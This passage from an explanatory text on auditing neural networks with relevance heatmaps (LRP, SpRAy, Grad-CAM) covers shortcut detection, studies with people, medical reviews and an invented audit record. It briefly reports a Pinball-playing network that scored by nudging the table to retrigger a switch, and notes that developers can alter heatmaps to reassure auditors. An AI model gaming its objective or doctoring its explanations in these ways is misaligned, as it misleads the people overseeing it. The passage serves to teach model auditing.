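Random sampling also covers only inputs like those in the sample. Lee and colleagues describe an internal feature of a language model that seemed to control whether the model refused a request. Researchers had identified the feature on text in chat format, and their interpretation did not hold for ordinary web text. A bearing network may likewise rely on vibration strength on one test rig and on something else in a factory with other machines nearby.

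Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a network can rely on the right evidence and weigh it badly. Suppose the true remaining life is $1 - d$, where $d$ is the damage, and a network predicts $1 - 0.5d$. For a damage of 0.8, it predicts 0.6 instead of 0.2. If the bias gets its own share of the relevance, the damage gets −0.4, whereas in a correct model it would get −0.8. Once each heatmap is scaled by its largest input relevance, the two are identical, so the error shows up only when the predictions are compared with actual lifetimes.

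### Experiments with people

A heatmap might still be useful if it helps people decide when to rely on a prediction. To test this, researchers compare the decisions of people who see the model's output and an explanation with those of people who see only the output. They also measure how well people and the model each do alone. Without these comparisons, an explanation can seem helpful just because the model is accurate.

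It also matters what researchers measure. Suppose a network is right about 80 of 100 bearings, and an engineer may overrule it. For simplicity, overruling a wrong prediction always corrects it, and overruling a right one always spoils it. These are invented numbers for three situations:

| | Right predictions overruled | Wrong predictions overruled | Predictions accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
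| No heatmap | 10 | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| Heatmap that only reassures | 4 | 4 | 92 | 80 |
| Heatmap that exposes errors | 4 | 14 | 82 | 90 |

A study that asked only how often people accepted the predictions would prefer the heatmap that merely reassures.

Haufe and colleagues report that a growing number of studies find that explanations do not improve the joint performance of people and AI. People in these studies used explanations to predict how well the AI would do, but neither their predictions nor the trust that the explanations created correlated with its actual performance. One of the studies found that people accepted the AI's recommendations whether or not the recommendations were correct.

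Haufe and colleagues cite only unfavourable results, from studies of explanations in general, not LRP specifically. These studies are good evidence that explanations do not automatically improve decisions, but they don't rule out a benefit for a particular task and group of users.

Heatmaps can still be useful for forming hypotheses. Becker and colleagues' heatmaps of male and female voices, for instance, were useful because they led the researchers to test whether the network relied on pitch.

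### Evidence from medicine

Medicine has the most to gain from explanations that catch errors, but few studies measure whether they do. Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, reviewed 371 studies published from 2017 to 2024. Of these, 305 used only methods that explain a finished model, mostly heatmaps and feature rankings. The review counted how the studies checked their explanations:

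| Check | Studies |
|---|---|
| Any validation of the explanations | 193 (52%) |
| Judgement by experts or users | 104 |
| Mixed methods | 74 |
| Quantitative measures | 10 |
| Comparison with clinical knowledge | 8 |
| No validation reported | 178 (48%) |

(Some studies fall into more than one category.)

Experts usually judged whether an explanation agreed with medical reasoning, which is a test of plausibility. The quantitative measures mostly assessed the model's predictions, not its explanations. Validation was more common for mammography (77%) and ultrasound (72%) than for computed tomography (45%) and MRI (43%).

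The proportion of studies that reported building their model into a decision support system rose from 6% in 2017–2023 to 17% in 2024, which is a sign of progress. But the review shows that most of the field has not tried to find out whether heatmaps help doctors. The review can't settle that question itself, because it describes research practice and does not estimate whether explanations improved diagnoses.

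Innani and colleagues reach a similar view of heatmaps in pathology after surveying more than 100 studies. They argue that a heatmap shows where a model focused, but not whether its prediction came from sound reasoning or a coincidental correlation. They ask for three further kinds of evidence, though few studies test all three: that changing the highlighted region changes the prediction, that the model responds to clinically defined concepts, and that explanations stay consistent across hospitals, scanners and stains.

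They still recommend LRP, along with integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, for estimating how much each region contributed, as long as researchers report the propagation rules and test faithfulness. They also advise showing at least one gradient-based and one perturbation-based explanation of the same slide and describing any disagreement. For the perturbations, they suggest blurring a region or filling it with neighbouring tissue. The main obstacle is computing time, because a slide can contain billions of pixels and the more precise methods, including LRP, often take hours per slide.

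Researchers also disagree about whether doctors need such explanations at all. A panel of 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology classed accurate reference labels, good performance and generalisability as essential for AI-based biomarkers, but explainability only as recommended. Innani and colleagues argue that explanations are not always necessary but contribute strongly to trust, especially for new tools and high-risk decisions. The panel's priorities fit the evidence better, because even a plausible heatmap can't show how often a model is wrong, which a clinical trial can measure.

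## What heatmaps can contribute to an audit

Auditors usually ask specific questions about a model, often whether its accuracy depends on a shortcut, rather than whether it deserves trust overall. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of the task. For example, a network that reads X-rays may respond to a hospital's tag in the corner of the image instead of the disease.

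A faithful heatmap can support the claim that a model uses a particular shortcut, especially if the prediction changes when the auditor removes the suspected feature. But no set of heatmaps can establish that a model is free of shortcuts, because that claim covers every input and every possible shortcut.

### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) reported the best-known success in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They used the 9,963 photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007 to compare a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model for which LRP also has rules. Both recognised horses accurately.

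The neural network's heatmaps showed relevance on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's showed it mostly in the lower left corner, where some photographs had a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which nobody had noticed before. Test accuracy could not expose the classifier's reliance on the tag, because the test pictures had the same tags.

The researchers then edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's evidence for "horse" but hardly affected the neural network. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". The researchers used the heatmap to choose what to test, and the edits confirmed that the classifier depended on the tag.

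Missing relevance can also be a clue. One network played the video game Pinball better than people do, but its heatmaps showed no relevance on the flippers. Lapuschkin and colleagues watched the games and found that the network moved the ball to a high-scoring switch, then nudged the table so that the ball triggered the switch repeatedly.

### Sorting heatmaps into strategies

Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), the method mentioned earlier for sorting large numbers of heatmaps into groups.

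SpRAy starts by computing an LRP heatmap for every picture of interest and shrinking all the heatmaps to the same small size. It then measures how similar they are. A common measure for two heatmaps $h_i$ and $h_j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|h_i - h_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This similarity is 1 for identical heatmaps and approaches 0 as they become more different, at a rate set by $\sigma$. The similarities form a matrix $S$. SpRAy computes the eigenvalues of $L = I - D^{-1}S$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of the row sums of $S$. The number of very small eigenvalues indicates how many groups of heatmaps there are.

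Suppose four heatmaps form two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.1 across pairs. If we ignore each heatmap's similarity to itself, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.33, 1.83 and 1.83. The largest jump, called the eigengap, comes after the second value, which suggests two groups. The eigenvectors for the small eigenvalues give each heatmap a few coordinates, which an ordinary clustering algorithm can use to find the groups. A person still has to decide whether each group represents a legitimate strategy.

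For the horse pictures, SpRAy found four groups: a horse with its rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment. It also found a shortcut in the neural network that had seemed sound. That network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others at the edges. In aeroplane pictures, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

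### A harder test of SpRAy

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy, along with several methods for removing shortcuts, under much less favourable conditions. Most of their networks were trained on only 800 pictures. In the versions shown below, the shortcut agreed with the label in 98% of the pictures, except in the ovarian follicle data, which had a weaker, naturally occurring shortcut.

Average group accuracy gives equal weight to each combination of label and shortcut, so a network that relies entirely on the shortcut scores about 50%:

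| Task | Shortcut | Validation accuracy | Average group accuracy on test data | The same after the best overall repair | Quality of SpRAy's groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 97.5% | 51.1% | 94.5% | Almost perfect |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 94.0% | 51.3% | 79.6% | Poor for the rare groups |
| Blond or not | Gender | 92.0% | 72.7% | 79.1% | Unusable |
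| Cancer in tissue | Colour cast of the hospital's images | 99.0% | 55.3% | 78.7% | Usable for one class only |
| Stage of ovarian follicles | Follicle size | 89.3% | 72.5% | 83.9% | Moderate |

The network for detecting cancer in tissue classified 99% of the validation images correctly, but it did barely better than chance when all combinations were weighted equally. An auditor who had only the developer's validation score would see no reason for concern.

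SpRAy worked reliably only for the squares, where the shortcut was simple and easy to see. In the smiling task, only 20% of the 30 pictures it placed in one of the rare groups belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so Delzer and Bender drew the boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots. They knew which shortcut they were looking for, and doubt that someone who didn't could get the same results. Clear-looking heatmaps did not reliably produce better groups either.

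Some of SpRAy's apparent failures could still help an auditor. It grouped some of the tissue pictures by a black bar covering part of the image, and some of the portraits by background colour. Delzer and Bender had not planted either feature, but both were probably correlated with the labels in their small samples. The black bar, for example, appeared in only one class.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the best repair overall, ranking first in six of nine settings. It changes a picture just enough to flip the model's prediction. A teacher then checks whether the changed picture actually belongs to the other class. If it doesn't, the method adds the picture to the training data with its old label. The teacher in these experiments was a network trained on balanced data. An auditor may not have such a network and would then need a human expert as the teacher.

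Most of the other repairs require labels showing which pictures contain the shortcut. With correct labels, one method raised the average group accuracy on the follicles from 72.5% to 79.8%. With SpRAy's labels, the same method lowered it to 68.8%. Roughly identifying the affected pictures may therefore be enough to report a shortcut, but not to remove it.

### Shortcuts that are absent from the picture

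A heatmap explains the score for one input, so it can miss a shortcut that relies on a feature absent from that input. Suppose a network's score for "sheep" is $3p + s$, where $p$ is 1 if the picture contains a red patch and 0 otherwise, and $s$ measures how much the animal looks like a sheep. For a picture with $s = 1$ and no patch, the relevances are 0 for the patch and 1 for the animal. The heatmap shows no sign of the shortcut, although adding the patch would raise the score from 1 to 4.

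In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) created this situation by adding a red square to the training pictures of sheep but not of cows. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. The Grad-CAM heatmap for one such mistake mainly highlighted the sheep.

They found the cause by examining the training data instead. For a test picture and a training picture, they calculated how the network's weights would have to change to reduce the error on each, and compared the directions of the two changes. If the directions are similar, learning from one picture also helps with the other. The most influential training pictures showed sheep with the red square. A second heatmap, of the pixels in a training picture that produced this influence, highlighted the square.

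An absent shortcut doesn't always go unnoticed, though. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a set of lecture notes written largely by an AI model, describes a network that tells cats from cars. Every training picture of a car had a white marker of 5 by 5 pixels in the top left corner. The network was right on 98% of test pictures with the marker and 63% of those without it. This is how often the peak of each heatmap fell exactly on the marker's position:

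| Network and test pictures | Plain gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without markers, pictures with marker | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with markers, pictures with marker | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with markers, pictures without marker | 56% | 92% |

The plain gradient can reveal an absent marker because it measures sensitivity, which in the sheep example is 3 with or without the patch. LRP is less likely to reveal one because it measures contribution. An auditor should therefore look at both sensitivity and relevance. The experiment was an easy case, with one small network and a marker that never moved. Someone who didn't know about the marker would have had to work out why an empty corner mattered.

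### Shortcuts the auditor does not know about

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this harder situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to pictures of a single class, using hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted a network as relying on one of these shortcuts only if adding the shortcut to pictures it had assigned to other classes made it reassign more than 85% of them to the shortcut's class.

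They tested four heatmap methods, none of which was LRP, along with a method that measures reliance on concepts chosen by the user and one that ranks training pictures by influence. If the auditor knew about the shortcut, the heatmaps could reveal the tag and the stripes but worked less well for the blur. If the auditor didn't know about it and had only pictures without it, none of the methods could detect it conclusively. The heatmaps also raised false alarms by highlighting the planted feature in networks that did not use it, much as Clark and colleagues later found with watermarks.

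Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how strongly they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Some saw explanations and others saw only predictions. No explanation helped people detect shortcuts if they had not heard that there might be any. Among those who had heard, only the concept method helped, and only for visible shortcuts.

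This is strong evidence against showing people a few heatmaps and asking whether anything looks wrong. It is weaker evidence about LRP, and it does not cover methods such as SpRAy that compare many heatmaps. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes a common measure for all types of explanation and argues that some may be able to detect unknown shortcuts.

Adebayo and colleagues also recommend a way to confirm that a network relies on a visible shortcut. The auditor should explain inputs that contain the shortcut, starting from the score of the class it appears with. In the horse example, the auditor would explain the "horse" score for pictures with the tag.

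### Mapping several shortcuts at once

A shortcut can appear in different places in different pictures, and averaging all the heatmaps would hide this. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a method that keeps these patterns separate. It uses LRP for convolutional networks and AttnLRP for vision transformers.

The method compares three networks. The first is the one under audit. The second learns the same task from balanced data, in which the suspected attribute no longer predicts the label. The third learns to recognise the attribute itself, such as a patient's sex. For each picture, the method divides the three heatmaps into a grid and ranks the squares by their average relevance. Let $u$, $w$ and $v$ be the rankings for the audited, balanced and attribute networks. The method removes from $u$ and $v$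 whatever a linear fit on $w$ can explain, and correlates the remainders:

$$\rho = \text{corr}(r_{u|w},\, r_{v|w})$$

The score is high if the audited network and the attribute network assign high relevance to the same squares beyond what the task explains. The correlation is a sum with one term per square, so the terms also form a map of where the networks agree. A similar calculation maps the task-related evidence. The method then sorts the maps into recurring patterns, eight in the main experiments.

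Of the ten pictures most typical of one pattern in a network that classified hair colour, nine showed men and eight showed people with blond hair. Blond men were rare in the training data, and the network was wrong on nine of the ten pictures. Achara and colleagues also used the patterns to predict which unseen pictures the network would get wrong. The fifth of the pictures ranked as riskiest contained well over a fifth of all errors, so a human reviewer could start there.

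They also masked an eighth of each picture to test whether the areas identified in the maps affected accuracy. In one convolutional network that classified birds, masking the areas of task evidence lowered accuracy by 26.5 percentage points, random masks lowered it by 8.7, and masking the shortcut areas raised it by 1.3. The result was less clear for skin lesions, where random masks lowered one network's accuracy more than masks over the task evidence did.

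The method tests one suspected attribute at a time. The auditor has to name it in advance, obtain pictures labelled with it, and train two extra networks. The maps also do not prove causation, and Achara and colleagues warn against reading them that way. A square can score highly because both networks gave it less relevance than expected.

### Training a network to have clean heatmaps

If LRP can reveal that a network relies on the background, a developer can also use it to discourage that reliance. Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, compute LRP heatmaps during training and penalise all relevance, positive or negative, outside a mask that marks the object. The resulting network, ISNet, needs no masks or heatmaps after training, so it runs as fast as an ordinary classifier.

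To test it, they added a shape to the background of every training picture, such as a circle for one class and a square for another. Some test pictures had matching shapes, while others had shapes that pointed to the wrong class. An ordinary network classified 192 of 201 dogs correctly with matching shapes, but only 10 with misleading ones. These are F1 scores for matching and misleading shapes, where 1 is perfect:

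| Training method | Dog breeds | COVID-19 in X-rays | Facial attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.93, 0.07 | 0.78, 0.20 | 0.97, 0.40 |
| ISNet, using LRP | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.78, 0.78 | 0.81, 0.81 |
| ISNet, using gradient times input | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.54, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| RRR, using plain gradients | 0.85, 0.30 | 0.46, 0.43 | 0.79, 0.56 |
| GAIN, using Grad-CAM | 0.94, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.22 | 0.89, 0.63 |
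| Cutting out the object first | 0.52, 0.52 | 0.62, 0.62 | 0.79, 0.79 |

ISNet did not use the shapes in any of the three tasks. Its score for dogs is low, but an ordinary network trained on the same pictures without shapes reached only 0.56, so the penalty barely lowered the score. The method requires a mask for every training picture, and it can't prevent shortcuts inside the mask, such as a collar that only one breed wears.

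After a network has been trained with a penalty on background relevance, a clean heatmap is weaker evidence that it ignores the background. The network can reduce the penalty either by ignoring the background or by using it in a way that the propagation rule does not capture. For instance, the signal-take-all rule would assign no relevance to a background that affected the prediction only by opening or closing a gate.

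GAIN and RRR also optimise heatmaps during training, and both still depended heavily on the shapes in the dog pictures. The convincing evidence for ISNet is therefore its performance with misleading shapes, because training did not optimise that performance. An auditor should ask whether the developer used heatmaps in training and, if so, rely on tests that change the input.

### Who should compute the heatmaps

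Heatmaps can be altered while a model's predictions stay the same. An auditor should therefore compute them independently instead of accepting the developer's, especially since the developer has a reason to choose the most reassuring examples.

LRP needs a forward and a backward pass through the model, so the auditor needs the weights, the architecture and the code that prepares the inputs. Occlusion requires none of these. Tracing a mistake to its source, as Bacha and George did, also requires the training data.

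A developer who doesn't want to hand over the weights could let the auditor run the analysis on the developer's computers. The auditor would then have to verify that the model being analyzed is the one in use. Comparing predictions isn't enough, because two models can make the same predictions but produce different heatmaps. Comparing digital fingerprints of the weight files would be a better check.

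Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that analysing large numbers of heatmaps could eventually help show that a system is fair and accountable, for example under the European Union's data protection law. Whether a heatmap could satisfy a legal duty depends on what the duty covers. A heatmap could help explain which inputs counted in one person's case, if someone also put it into words, but it could not show that a system never uses a forbidden attribute.

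### An audit record for a two-branch model

For a model with two branches, the record should let another auditor repeat the work and see how much the heatmaps could have missed. The example below describes an imaginary audit of a repaired version of the bearing network, using 200 randomly chosen recordings from late in the bearings' lives. All the numbers are invented.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
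| Rule | $z^B$ for pixels, $w^2$ for features, gamma (0.25) in convolutional layers, epsilon (0.001) in linear layers; gates, attention weights and standard deviations treated as constants; comparison with a new bearing |
| Totals per branch | Average prediction 0.12, so −0.88 to explain: image −0.50, features −0.30, biases −0.08 |
| Branch ablation | Prediction after swapping in data from a healthy bearing: image only 0.40, features only 0.25, both 0.93 |
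| Planted shortcut, image | Small square in the corner of training images near failure; adding it to healthy recordings lowers the prediction by 0.45; its area ranks first in 94% of heatmaps with the square and 3% without |
| Planted shortcut, features | Constant offset in the vertical sensor near failure; adding it lowers the prediction by 0.30; the mean ranks first among the features in 88% of cases with the offset and 20% without |
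| Random control | Replacing the most relevant tenth of the trace with healthy signal changes the prediction by 0.20, a random tenth by 0.05; in the audited network, the corner ranks first in 1% of images with the square |

In the ablation, swapping the image raises the prediction by 0.28 and swapping the features raises it by 0.13, but swapping both raises it by 0.81. The branches evidently overlap, as in the earlier example of a sum capped at 1, so the single swaps alone would underestimate each branch's contribution. The totals can't show this overlap.

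The auditor trains two copies of the network, each with a shortcut planted in a different branch, because a method that finds a square in an image may miss a sensor offset. After checking that each copy uses its shortcut, the auditor looks for it in the heatmaps. Here, LRP finds the square almost every time it is present and almost never when it is absent. The auditor should therefore explain recordings from every test rig and sensor that might have left a mark, not just a random sample.

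A change of 0.20 could simply mean that the network reacts to any edit, which is why the test also edits a random tenth of the trace. The 94% alone could mean that LRP highlights any conspicuous square, whether or not the network uses it, so it needs to be compared with the 1% from the audited network.

With this record, an auditor could report that the audited network shows no sign of using a corner mark like the planted one in recordings where such a mark is visible. A fainter mark, or one that moves around, would need its own planted test. The copies have different weights from the audited network, so their detection rates only estimate how well LRP would work on the original.
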